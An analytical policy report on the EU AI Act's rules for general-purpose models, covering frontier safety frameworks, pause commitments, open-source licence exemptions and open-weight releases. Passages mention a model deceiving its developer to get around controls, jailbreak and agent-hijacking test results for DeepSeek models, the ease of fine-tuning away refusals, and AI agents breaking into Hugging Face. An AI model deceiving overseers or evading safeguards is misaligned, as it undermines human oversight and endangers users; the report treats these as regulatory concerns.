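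Incident reports are harder to reuse across the Code and California's law. If someone stole a model's weights and no one had yet come to harm, the Code would require a report within five days, but California's definition covers such a theft only if it leads to death or injury. California also requires a report if, outside a test, a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Code's categories depend on harm, so they might not cover this until the deception led to something worse. A company could use one internal procedure to detect incidents, but it would need to check each incident against every definition and meet the shortest applicable deadline.

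American documents are less useful for meeting the EU's requirements, which are broader. For example, Measure 4.1 in *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial edition of the Code's text, requires tiers for all four compulsory risks. OpenAI's public framework has three tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation. OpenAI considers that field too new for tiers and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

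That may be a reasonable view of the science, but the Code makes no exception for it. The unredacted framework that OpenAI gives the AI Office may contain tiers for manipulation. If it doesn't, OpenAI seems not to comply with the Code on this point.

OpenAI's cyber tiers may also need an update. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said in August that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. In September, OpenAI classified Astra as "critical" and released it with limits on its cyber functions. The Preparedness Framework defines "critical" in almost the same words that the Frontier Governance Framework uses for tier 3, its highest cyber tier. The Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, so OpenAI would now need a fourth.

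Reuse also creates legal risk, because California can fine a company for breaking its own framework. A specific promise written for the AI Office becomes riskier once the company publishes it in California. OpenAI's framework contains few figures for test results or deadlines, and its section on outside experts describes what the company "may" do. Lawyers would have good reason to prefer that wording, even if the unredacted EU version is more precise.

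### Whether the Code still requires a stop

Anthropic's earlier policies committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Anthropic (2026) dropped this pledge in version 3.0 of its policy, announced in February. The company argues that the overall risk depends on every developer. If one paused while others continued with weak safeguards, it says, the least careful would set the pace, and the paused developer would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

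The current policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the industry. It still contains two firm commitments to delay, but both apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace Anthropic's entire research and engineering staff at a competitive cost or that come with a dramatic acceleration of AI progress.

Under the first commitment, if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Under the second, if all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. Otherwise, it would "strongly consider" pausing.

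Suppose that in 2027 Anthropic finishes a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Anthropic has installed the safeguards its policy promises, but attackers still get past them too often for the risk to be acceptable. A rival has just released a similar model with weaker safeguards. Neither commitment to delay applies unless the new model can also replace Anthropic's researchers or greatly accelerate AI progress. Even then, the rival's weak safeguards rule out the second commitment, and the first applies only if the rival's model is much less capable.

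Anthropic could therefore release the model under its own policy. If its main justification was that the model would add little to the total risk, its risk report would have to compare its safeguards with competitors' and explain the benefits of going ahead. Both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors, would have to approve the report.

By contrast, the Code's stopping rule (Measure 4.2) would require Anthropic, as a signatory, to improve the safeguards and reassess the model before releasing it.

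It could try to avoid this by arguing that the risk is acceptable because the rival's model already exists. The Code gives this argument some support. It requires companies to gather information about more than their own model, such as the capabilities of other models on the market. It also makes a similar comparison when it waives its security commitment for a model that is less capable than one anyone can download.

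But the waiver also weakens the argument, because it shows that the drafters wrote an explicit exception where they wanted comparisons with other models to matter. The stopping rule has no such exception and concerns the risks "stemming from the model" itself. The AI Office has also said it will accept arguments from marginal risk only in exceptional circumstances. The better reading is that a rival's release doesn't by itself make an unacceptable risk acceptable.

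Anthropic could find it even harder to argue that a model's risks are acceptable, because its policy commits it to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the industry's total risk. The AI Office could compare that admission with the EU model report, in which Anthropic would have to justify the same risks as acceptable.

So the Code still requires a company to stop, but that requirement depends on limits the company has set. The company could raise those limits in advance or withdraw from the Code. If it withdrew, the AI Office would have to rely on the general duty in Article 55 to mitigate systemic risks. It would also be difficult under that duty to defend releasing a model after the company's own tests had shown the safeguards to be inadequate.

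The stop may also apply only in Europe. If the model had its own pre-training run and Anthropic never placed it on the EU market, the company could sell it in the United States without breaching the Act. The Commission reads the Act as still imposing the duties if the model came from the same run as one already on sale in the EU. A company worried about falling behind competitors would therefore have a reason to launch a risky new model in America first.

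American law does little to prevent this. The first version of the RAISE Act prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but the amendment seems to have removed this rule. SB 53 has no comparable rule.

A company can still make a stopping rule binding in California by writing it into its published framework, because the state can penalise a large developer for not following its framework. OpenAI seems to have done so in its Frontier Governance Framework, which rules out deployment when the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. Its voluntary Preparedness Framework is more permissive. Fortune (2025) reported that under it OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI would have to follow the stricter document for any model both frameworks cover.

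### What a harmonised standard would do

Companies might avoid some of these differences if they could follow one technical standard. Under Article 40 of the Act, the Commission can ask the European standards organisations, mainly CEN and CENELEC, to write a harmonised standard. Companies, national standards bodies and public interest groups take part in the drafting. If the Commission accepts the standard, it publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. Providers that follow the standard then gain the presumption of conformity, which they don't get by signing the Code.

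Under Articles 53 and 55, providers can use codes of practice to show compliance until a harmonised standard is available, so a standard could eventually take over much of the Code's role.

There is no harmonised standard for general-purpose models yet, and the Commission doesn't appear to have formally requested one for the Chapter V duties. The European standards organisations have concentrated on high-risk systems. Even that work has been slow, and the missing standards were one reason for the delays set out in the Digital Omnibus.

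Companies can already use international standards for parts of the work. OpenAI draws on ISO 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI, and has aligned its security programme with ISO 27001 and related standards. Under the Code, signatories may be able to rely on international standards to the extent that these cover its provisions. But a certificate under either standard doesn't give the presumption of conformity, and neither standard sets the capability level at which a model's cyber or biological risks become unacceptable.

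### Whether industry should write the standards

In September 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called for industry-led standards. They argued that fast-changing industry practices, developed alongside government oversight, could address cybersecurity risks and avoid a competitive "race to the bottom" (Borak, 2026, *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*). Governments were examining the companies' recent hacking incidents at the time.

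Companies can revise their rules faster than a legislature or standards body. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, while the AI Office plans to review the Code at least every two years. Some of Anthropic's changes corrected real problems. In July, for example, it clarified that its threshold for automated research is not crossed if AI tools greatly speed up the work but other obstacles keep the overall pace of progress constant, since the threshold is meant to detect accelerating progress.

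Technical rules set early can also become outdated. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for using 1% of compute to draw out a model's abilities in tests, and for a sixfold buffer between tests and dangerous capability levels. A year later, the company replaced both with more general requirements because it expected specific methods to go out of date. If a harmonised standard had contained those figures, changing them would probably have taken much longer.

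The regulator may also struggle to keep up with frontier AI. In a statement that accompanies the unofficial edition of the *Code of Practice*, the chairs and vice-chairs responsible for the safety chapter warned that no one at the AI Office was responsible for following developments at the frontier. They recommended a dedicated foresight unit and an emergency procedure for updating the Code.

But companies can use the same freedom to weaken their rules. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge this way. In May 2025 it also excluded sophisticated insiders from the security standard for its most dangerous models at the time, reasoning that few employees could steal a model and that misuse by large numbers of users was the greater concern. Fortune reported that OpenAI would handle manipulation risks through its terms of service and monitoring instead of its Preparedness Framework. These decisions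 may have been defensible, but the companies made them about their own products, under commercial pressure, and without needing a regulator's approval.

The Code's safety chapter also goes "far beyond current industry practices", according to CSET, so the EU would have had weaker rules if it had adopted those practices in 2025.

A shared industry standard could still be better than separate company policies because it would reduce the pressure to copy the least careful competitor, but only if that competitor joins. Anthropic's own policy notes that developers may disagree about what counts as good risk assessment, and concludes that third parties should probably decide which developers must make safety arguments and whether those arguments are adequate. Its preferred long-term arrangement is therefore closer to supervision by the AI Office than "industry-led" suggests.

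Companies are best placed to write the parts that change quickly, such as methods for testing whether a model is hiding its abilities or measuring how well it can break into networks. They have a much weaker claim to decide how much risk the public should accept. If an industry text that also set limits on acceptable risk became a harmonised standard, companies would gain a presumption of conformity from limits they had largely written themselves. The Commission would therefore need to examine the limits separately from the test methods before publishing the reference to the standard.

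## Which licences earn the open-source exemption

A company that gives its model away can skip some of the Act's documentation requirements if the model carries no systemic risk and its licence meets the Act's definition of free and open-source. Some of the best-known open-weight models do not qualify.

### What a provider saves

A provider that qualifies doesn't have to prepare either set of documentation or appoint an authorised representative, but it must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary. The European Commission explains that these two duties remain because publishing a model doesn't necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the developer complied with copyright law.

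The exemption saves little for a company like Meta, which has lawyers and European offices. It matters more to a small Korean developer, for example, which would otherwise have to find and pay a representative in the EU. The AI Office also loses the technical documentation, which includes the compute and energy figures it would want if it doubted that an open model was below 10^25 FLOP.

Some developers need no exemption because they aren't providers. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide published on Hugging Face, points out that the Act covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity. Under the EU's general guidance on product rules, occasional supplies by hobbyists or charities normally don't count as commercial. Nobody has yet settled how this applies to AI models, and the developer guide says it will probably be decided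 case by case.

### What the licence has to allow

A provider loses the exemption if its licence withholds any one of the four rights to access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The European Commission gives four examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

- limiting use to research or other non-commercial purposes
- forbidding people to distribute the model or its components
- restricting use above a certain number of users, for example by requiring an additional licence
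- requiring a separate commercial licence for specific uses

A provider may require users to credit it and keep its copyright notice. For safety reasons, it may also check who is downloading the model, as long as it doesn't discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin.

The guidelines also accept copyleft terms, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to keep it under the same licence. This seems to conflict with another passage in the guidelines, under which people should be able to redistribute modified versions on closed, proprietary terms. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?* interprets the guidelines as accepting both kinds of licence.

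Besides using a qualifying licence, a developer must publish the model's weights, architecture and information on usage, clearly enough for people to work with. The usage information has to cover the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means needed to build it into an AI system. A developer that uploads only the weights under a permissive licence would therefore not qualify for the exemption.

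In practice, an exempt provider mostly publishes what it would otherwise have to send to downstream companies, except for the details of where the training data came from.

### Payment and other monetisation

*Recital 103*, on the European Commission's website, denies the exemption to models that are "provided against a price or otherwise monetised", including through technical support or other services related to the model. A literal reading would exclude most companies that publish weights, because many of them also sell access to the same models through their own servers.

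The guidelines are more generous about paid services, which don't count as monetisation if they are optional and the model remains free to use without them. Mistral can let people download Ministral 3 8B and also charge for using it through an API, because nobody has to pay for the API to get the model. Mistral would lose the exemption if it offered the model only on its own platform and either charged for access or ran paid advertisements there.

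The European Commission also lets a provider sell "premium versions of the model with advanced features", but it treats every version a provider derives from one pre-training run as the same model. If the free version is open and the premium version is closed, that model is both open and closed. The guidelines don't address this case. The sensible reading is that the provider needs to document only the closed version.

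The Commission lists dual licensing as a form of monetisation, meaning that a model is free for academics but costs money for commercial use or use above a certain scale. Software companies also use the term for releasing a program under a copyleft licence, which lets anyone use it commercially for free, and selling a second licence to customers who want to keep their modifications closed. The Commission's objection doesn't fit this arrangement well, because these customers pay only to be released from a condition that the guidelines accept. A cautious provider would still ask the AI Office first.

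Personal data can also count as payment. A developer that asks for a name and email address before a download keeps the exemption if it uses them only for security, but loses it if they end up on a marketing list. The recital would also allow the developer to use the data to improve compatibility or interoperability, but the guidelines omit those purposes.

### Seven licences compared

The table applies these conditions to models released in 2025, on the assumption that none of them carries systemic risk.

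| Licence | Model | Deciding clause | Exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | Ministral 3 8B (Mistral) | Keep the notices and mark changed files | Yes |
| MIT | DeepSeek-R1 | Keep the copyright notice | Yes |
| Modified MIT (Moonshot AI) | Kimi K2 | Very large commercial users must display the model's name | Probably |
| Modified MIT (Mistral) | Devstral 2 | No rights for companies with monthly revenue above $20 million | No |
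| Llama 4 Community License | Llama 4 Scout and Maverick (Meta) | Companies with over 700 million monthly users need a separate licence | No |
| CC BY-NC 4.0 | Command A (Cohere) | Non-commercial use only | No |
| Gemma Terms of Use | Gemma 3 (Google) | Users must follow a list of prohibited uses | Doubtful |

Apache 2.0 and MIT are the clearest candidates for the exemption. The MIT licence lets people do almost anything with the material as long as they keep the copyright notice. Apache 2.0 adds a patent licence, which ends for anyone who sues over patents in the same work. This condition doesn't limit what people can use the model for. According to *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*, both licences are likely to qualify, as is OpenMDW, a permissive licence written for models.

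The two modified MIT licences show that a licence's name can be a poor guide to whether it qualifies. For Kimi K2, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI added one condition to the MIT licence. A company must display the name "Kimi K2" in any commercial product built on the model that has more than 100 million monthly users or brings in more than $20 million a month. The user threshold resembles one of the Commission's examples of disqualifying terms. But the company only has to give credit, which the guidelines allow. It doesn't need permission or have to pay, so the licence probably qualifies.

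Mistral's version for Devstral 2, a coding model, also sets a threshold of $20 million in monthly revenue, but a company above it has no rights under the licence and must ask Mistral for a commercial one. The licence therefore doesn't meet the requirement for a right to use the model, and it also counts as monetisation because use above a certain scale costs money.

Cohere's licence for Command A fails on the first item in the Commission's list. An academic could use the model freely, but a company would need a commercial agreement to put it into a product.

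### Llama

In April 2025, 31 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to rule that models with such restrictions aren't open source under the Act. Their letter, which the Open Source Initiative published as *Mislabelling of Open Source AI and consequences for enforcement* (2025), argued that Llama, its main example, is free only until a business wants to compete with Meta.

The letter was partly out of date. It objected that Meta prohibits people from using Llama to train other AI systems, but Meta had dropped that ban with Llama 3.1 in 2024. The licence now requires developers who distribute a model trained this way to put "Llama" at the start of its name. The letter also objected that anyone who builds a highly successful system on Llama has to negotiate a special licence. Under the Llama 4 licence, this applies only to the handful of companies that already had 700 million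 users in the month before Meta released the model, not to start-ups that reach that number later.

Even so, the clause disqualifies the licence from the exemption. It is almost identical to the Commission's example of requiring an additional licence above a certain number of monthly users, and the guidelines make no exception for a limit that few companies will ever reach.

Llama 4 has a further problem. Its acceptable-use policy withholds the licence for multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people living in the EU and companies based there. Both released Llama 4 models are multimodal. A licence that excludes all of them can hardly give "anyone interested" access. (Whether Meta is then the provider at all is a separate question, which depends on the rules for developers that exclude the EU.)

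### Limits written for safety

Suppose a developer adds a sentence to the MIT licence forbidding the use of its model to develop biological weapons. The European Commission's guidelines contain two answers on whether that licence still qualifies for the exemption. In one paragraph, the Commission says that a licence should allow use without any restrictions except those on attribution and on sharing under the same terms. Four paragraphs later, it says that a provider may include "specific, safety-oriented terms" against uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. These terms must be proportionate, objective and non-discriminatory.

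The second passage should probably prevail, because it deals with safety directly. The Commission also seems to have added it deliberately, since Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) lists it among the changes between the consultation draft and the final text. The developer with the biological-weapons clause would therefore keep the exemption. But the passage is hard to reconcile with the Act's requirement that users can "freely" use the model, and a court might reject it.

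Most real safety policies are much longer than one sentence. Google's policy for Gemma 3 prohibits using the model to help with crime and dangerous activities. It also prohibits sexually explicit content made for gratification, which is lawful for adults in most of Europe. Google can also restrict use of the model if it reasonably believes someone has broken the terms. Some of these limits would pass the Commission's test and others probably wouldn't. Since the licence has to qualify as a whole, Google could lose the exemption over one excessive prohibition.

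This arguably penalises caution, which would be strange for a safety law. A developer that publishes a model with no limits gets the exemption automatically, while one that tries to rule out harmful uses has to worry about whether each prohibition is proportionate.

The argument is weakened by how little licence terms do to prevent harm. Someone planning a biological attack won't be deterred by the risk of a copyright claim, and a developer can't see what people do with a model on their own computers. The terms mostly burden honest users, who have to work out whether their product falls under a vague prohibition and may lose the right to use the model if they get it wrong. Open-source advocates have also always objected most to limits on use. Piana (2024), of the Open Source Initiative, argued in a presentation that the term "open source" would be diluted if developers could apply it to models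 with restrictions on fields of use or business models.

The Commission's compromise seems about right. It allows a narrow clause against a serious danger, which hardly burdens honest users, but not a general code of conduct. A developer can put further advice in a separate, non-binding document without affecting the licence.

### The dispute over training data

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. According to Euronews (2024), the work took about two years and involved 70 people, including representatives of Microsoft, Meta and Google. Wolters Kluwer's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* finds that the OSI's definition is close to Article 53(2) on the four freedoms. The two differ on what else a developer has to publish and on safety limits.

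| | AI Act, on the Commission's reading | OSI definition |
|---|---|---|
| Public weights | Required | Required |
| Code used for training | Not required | Required |
| Information about the training data | Only the summary due from every provider | Enough for a skilled person to build an equivalent system |
| The training data itself | Not required | Not required |
| Safety limits on use | Allowed if narrow | Not allowed |

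The required summary of training content falls far short of the OSI's standard. Mistral's summary for Ministral 3 8B, in which Mistral ticked the box for "more than 10 trillion" tokens, would not help anyone rebuild the model.

The 31 lawmakers wanted the Commission to take this gap into account. They argued that companies building on a model, especially small ones, can't properly assess its risks for privacy, bias and copyright if they know little about its data. The exemption makes this worse by removing the duty to tell them where the data came from. They can test an open-weight model's behaviour, but it is very hard to work out from the weights whether the developer had permission to use a particular photo archive.

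Other critics think that even the OSI asks for too little. In a thread on the OSI's forum, *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules*, a participant reports that the Free Software Foundation and the Software Freedom Conservancy share concerns about training data, and that the Conservancy thinks a proper definition could take a decade. The participant also warns that treating open weights as open source appeals to lawmakers because it makes the problems with training data seem to disappear.

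The usual reply is that developers often can't publish their data. All Things Open notes that the EU's exceptions for text and data mining let a developer train on copyrighted works but not redistribute them, and that a duty to publish would rule out open models trained on private medical records. The *OSAID FAQ* adds that works in the public domain in one country may be protected in another. These are good reasons not to require the data itself, but much weaker reasons not to require a description of it, which is all the OSI asks for.

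A better objection is that the OSI's standard would leave very few models with the exemption. DeepSeek, Mistral and most other developers of open-weight models don't describe their training data in anything like the detail it requires. Smaller developers would then have to hire representatives and write documentation, and some might stop offering their models in Europe. The models that would still qualify are mainly research projects, such as the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2, whose training data and code are public.

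The Commission also had little choice about training data. Article 53(2) lists what must be public, training data isn't on the list, and guidelines can interpret the list but not add to it. The lawmakers therefore didn't get what they wanted on data, but three months after their letter the Commission did rule out licence restrictions they opposed, such as Llama's user limit.

They have the stronger policy argument, though. The exemption is based on the idea that open models are already transparent, but when a provider doesn't disclose its training data, many downstream companies lack the information they most need. The AI Office could reduce the problem without changing the exemption, since it writes the template for the training summary. If it asked for narrower size bands and more detail about sources, every provider would have to supply them, whatever its licence.

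## Releasing the weights of a model with systemic risk

The open-source exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, so an open-source licence doesn't relieve their developers of any of the Act's duties. But Chapter V doesn't forbid them to publish the weights. The Code requires companies to protect a model's weights only until they publish or delete them, which implies that some will publish.

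The duties in Article 55 are hard to meet in practice after a developer releases a model's weights. They continue for as long as the model is on the market, but the developer loses most of its control over the model once other people have copies.

### Which open models are probably above the threshold

On the estimates given earlier, Llama 3.1 405B is clearly above the threshold, Mistral Large 4 probably is, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro may well have crossed it during reinforcement learning. Meta has until 2 August 2027 to comply because it released its model in 2024.

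It is harder to tell whether other strong Chinese models, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, exceed the compute threshold, because a model's capability doesn't reliably indicate its training compute. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has said that Moonshot built Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model. If he is right, the compute Anthropic used to train Fable doesn't count towards Kimi K3's total.

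### A release at 2 × 10^25 FLOP

Suppose a company trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens, which takes about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The company has signed the Code and wants to publish the weights under the MIT licence. The table shows how publication affects its duties.

| Task | Before the weights are public | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Possible | Possible, and easier for outsiders |
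| Risk assessment | Possible | Harder, because other people change the model |
| Monitoring | Possible for testers and preview users | Much harder |
| Fixing faults | Possible | Harder, because old copies remain |
| Incident reporting | Possible | Harder, because the company has no logs |
| Withdrawal | Possible | Possible only for the company's own downloads and services |
| Recall | Simple, because few people have copies | Nearly impossible |
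| Protecting the weights | Possible | No longer required by the Code |

A company can finish evaluating a model before release, but planning to publish the weights changes what it needs to test. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, safeguards must be robust against attacks that include fine-tuning, "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". Once the weights are public, nobody can refuse a suspicious fine-tuning job, so the most important test results are those for the model without its safeguards.

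This could decide whether the company can publish the weights at all. In the earlier cyber example, the developer met its own condition for release only by running filters on its servers. Published weights would not include those filters, and anyone running the model could choose not to add similar ones. The developer's framework would therefore allow it to sell access to the model but not to publish the weights.

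A company can build some safeguards into the model itself by removing dangerous material from the training data or training the model to refuse certain requests. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that, according to researchers, undoing an open model's refusals through further training takes surprisingly little effort. Removing data should be more durable than training refusals because the model never learns the dangerous material, but someone who has that material can add it through further training.

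After release, the company can see how customers use the model on its own servers, but not what people do with downloaded copies. It can still follow the Code's suggestions to watch public forums, software repositories and known malware. The Code also suggests monitoring a model's hidden reasoning, but expressly limits this to models whose weights are not public.

The Code also ends monitoring when a model's "retirement" takes it off the market. The company could apparently end this commitment by removing the model from its website and API, although thousands of copies might still be in use.

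Fixing a fault is harder for a similar reason. If the model turns out to help with an attack it should refuse, the company can publish a corrected version. Honest users will probably install it, but an attacker will keep the old one.

Reports on serious incidents are harder to complete. The final report should explain which inputs and outputs led to the harm, but the company won't have them if the attacker used a private copy. It may not be able to tell whether the attacker used its model or another company's. The Code asks companies to look for incidents in police and media reports and to tell users how to report incidents. These reports will probably be this company's main source of information.

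If the risk becomes unacceptable after release, the Code requires the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary". The company can remove its own download page and ask other sites to do the same. A new licence could restrict later versions, but people who received the model under the MIT licence would presumably keep their rights. The Commission can also request a recall, according to its *Article 93* page, but a request can't bring back copies that people have already downloaded. The company therefore has to decide before publication whether the risks will still be acceptable after the next serious flaw is found.

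Releasing the weights makes only the cybersecurity duty easier to meet, because there are then no secret weights to steal. Before release, the company still needs all the Code's security measures, because a thief could otherwise obtain the model before the company has finished testing it.

### Relief for models weaker than an open one

The Code waives its security commitment for models that are less capable than a model whose weights can be downloaded. This waiver mainly benefits companies that keep their weights secret, and it benefits them more as open models improve. If open models are four months behind the closed frontier, a company could stop following the Code's security measures for a closed model about four months after releasing it. The company's newest model would normally still need protection.

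The waiver doesn't depend on who published the open model. A Chinese developer that has never signed the Code could release a strong model and reduce the security commitment of every signatory whose model is weaker. If the most capable model in the world were open, the commitment wouldn't apply to any weaker model.

The Code doesn't specify how to compare two models' capabilities. A closed model might be worse than an open one at most tasks but better at designing pathogens. The Code tells signatories to interpret all its provisions in light of the aim of reducing systemic risk, so the sensible reading is that the closed model must be weaker for every systemic risk its developer has identified. A company that relied on average benchmark scores could leave a dangerous model poorly protected.

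Companies will still protect expensive models from competitors. The waiver also applies only to the Code, so the AI Office could still ask whether a company's security was "adequate" under Article 55.

There is no similar waiver for testing or risk assessment. The company in the example could try to have its model treated as "similarly safe or safer" when compared with an older open model, such as Llama 3.1 405B. But the company would need to know a lot about Llama beyond its weights, and a model trained with 2026 methods would probably score too high to qualify.

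### How far open models are behind

NDTV's *The Great AI Rift*, an opinion piece, cites an estimate that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed models in 2026. According to the Manhattan Institute, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found that the best open Chinese models were 4 to 7 months behind, down from 6 to 10 months a year earlier. The AI Security Institute's figures cover only cyber tasks, such as finding software flaws and breaking into web applications, so they don't show how far behind open models are in biology.

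Closed models still lead. *Media Monitor* reports that they held the top eight places on a widely used ranking by the company Artificial Analysis in October 2026. The gap in months between open and closed models doesn't measure how much weaker the open ones are, because four months of progress at the frontier can mean a minor update or a large improvement.

The gap gives a rough idea of how long the safeguards on closed models can keep a dangerous ability out of reach. If a closed model first becomes able to break into well-defended networks in January, the UK figures suggest a downloadable model could do the same between May and August. Software companies and network owners would have until then to find and fix security flaws, with the closed model's help if its developer gives them access.

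### Evidence on the added risk

The usual measure of an open release's danger is its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. Marginal risk depends on which tools are already available, so the first open model that can help build a weapon may add a lot of risk, while a fifth model with the same ability adds little.

Anthropic published a report in late September 2026 arguing that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 poses a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone can download and modify it. Anthropic screens requests to its own models and can close accounts, but a developer can do neither when someone runs a downloaded copy. Anthropic competes with Z.ai for customers, so a similar finding from an independent tester would carry more weight.

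The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's models in 2025. With common jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past safeguards), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on DeepSeek's models were also 12 times more likely on average than those built on the American models to be hijacked, or made to work against their user by an attacker.

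These results reflect how DeepSeek trained its models more than the fact that their weights are open. OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model in the same study. Jailbreak tests are also a poor measure of what determined attackers can do with an open model, because attackers can remove its safeguards instead of looking for a prompt that gets past them. The tests are more useful to honest users, who need to know whether an attacker could take over their agent.

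The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, argues in its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* that thousands of model variants without safeguards already circulate freely. That makes it hard to rely on refusals as the main protection for an open model. But the number of variants doesn't show how many people use them to cause serious harm, or whether those people would have failed without them.

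There is also some evidence that open weights help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the safeguards on closed frontier models blocked the company's requests for help analysing the attack. Hugging Face finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model that it ran on its own servers. This is only one case, and developers of closed models could solve the same problem by loosening restrictions for vetted security teams, though they would have to arrange that access before an attack.

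The evidence shows that open models are capable and that their safeguards are weak, but not how many additional attacks they cause. That uncertainty matters more for an open release than for a closed one, because the developer can't withdraw the weights when better evidence arrives.

### Why European companies want open weights

Cost is the most immediate reason to use open-weight models. The European digital bank Revolut says its coding costs fell by 90% after it moved 2,000 engineers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools to Chinese open-weight models, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*. The German software company SAP has replaced some of its most expensive models with open-weight ones. Anyone with enough hardware can offer an open model to customers, so hosting companies compete on price.

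The German search engine Ecosia replaced OpenAI's models with Mistral's in May 2026, then left Mistral in October for a group of open models that includes the Chinese Qwen, GLM and Kimi. Observator News' *UE testează modele chinezești de inteligență artificială* reports that the company says its costs roughly halved and quality improved. Its chief executive, Christian Kroll, said Mistral's models were a year behind the competition. Mistral also publishes open weights, so Ecosia's choice depended mostly on performance, reliability and who controls the supplier.

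Companies that announce a switch to open-weight models are likely to be the ones that saved money, and their figures may leave out some of the work of running and securing the models. Reports on wider adoption also disagree. In a Capgemini survey cited by Cybernews, nearly 6 in 10 senior executives at large companies planned to use more of these cheaper models over the next year, but NDTV reports that large companies' use of open models has fallen.

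The other main reason is fear of losing access to American models. In mid-June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreigners from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. It lifted the order in early July, according to cash.ch's *Nach US-Blockade*. Nobody else can switch off a model that a company has downloaded and runs on its own servers, so these customers want the same feature that makes a recall nearly impossible.

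A second legal commentary on 虎嗅网 reports that Siemens has expanded its work with Alibaba Cloud and is building Qwen into its software for managing products. It quotes Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the think tank Bruegel, who considers Chinese open models more attractive to Europe than ever but warns that Europe can't depend on them.

She may be cautious partly because China could stop publishing open-weight models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that President Xi called for openness in July 2026 but also for "security and controllability", and concludes that China has not decided how to balance the two. If China did stop, European companies would keep the models they had already downloaded, but those would soon be out of date.

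Security is another concern. The security company CrowdStrike found in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when a prompt mentioned subjects sensitive in China, such as Tibet. In June 2026, the consultancy Booz Allen reported that three of the four Chinese coding models it tested wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government. Neither result proves deliberate sabotage, and there is no public evidence that the Chinese state has planted a hidden flaw in a model. But a European company can't tell from public weights how a developer trained the model, so it can't rule out such a flaw.

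Open weights also let researchers examine a model's internal workings and repeat an experiment on exactly the same version. According to an August study that NDTV cites, 44% of this year's research papers that used a single family of models used an open one.

### The EU's own tests

Two EU bodies have begun testing Chinese open-weight models, according to an October 2026 Politico report relayed by the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. A Commission spokesman confirmed that the Joint Research Centre was evaluating the models, and the head of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, said his team was testing them too.

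The Joint Research Centre is comparing the models' capabilities, limitations and risks with those of leading American and European models. It runs them on its own secure computers and has not negotiated special access with the developers. The Commission doesn't plan to use the models in its own work.

As the tests show, open weights can help a regulator. An outside evaluator can download and modify them to test the model without its safeguards, which would require the developer's cooperation if the model were closed. Such tests could give the Commission evidence for designating an efficient model below the compute threshold as having systemic risk, but they come too late to influence the decision to publish the weights.

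The two bodies will also build a secure platform for testing AI in cybersecurity. The platform is part of a July 2026 EU plan that also aims to increase the EU's capacity to evaluate AI in support of the AI Office (European Commission, 2026). In the same plan, the Commission urged organisations to start using freely available AI models to look for flaws in their own software, according to cash.ch.

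### Whether and when to publish

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is the best-known supporter of open release. On 24 July 2026, 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and IBM, asked the US government not to restrict open-weight models. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that such restrictions would harm innovation and liberty more than the models harm security. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a few companies from gaining too much power. Some supporters also have a commercial interest. Nvidia sells the chips that open models need, and Meta earns its money from advertising.

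Supporters often compare open models with open-source software, where anyone can find a flaw and fix it, as Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation does in Cybernews. The comparison works for flaws that hurt users, because they want the repaired version, but not for misuse, because someone who wants help with an attack has no reason to install a version that refuses.

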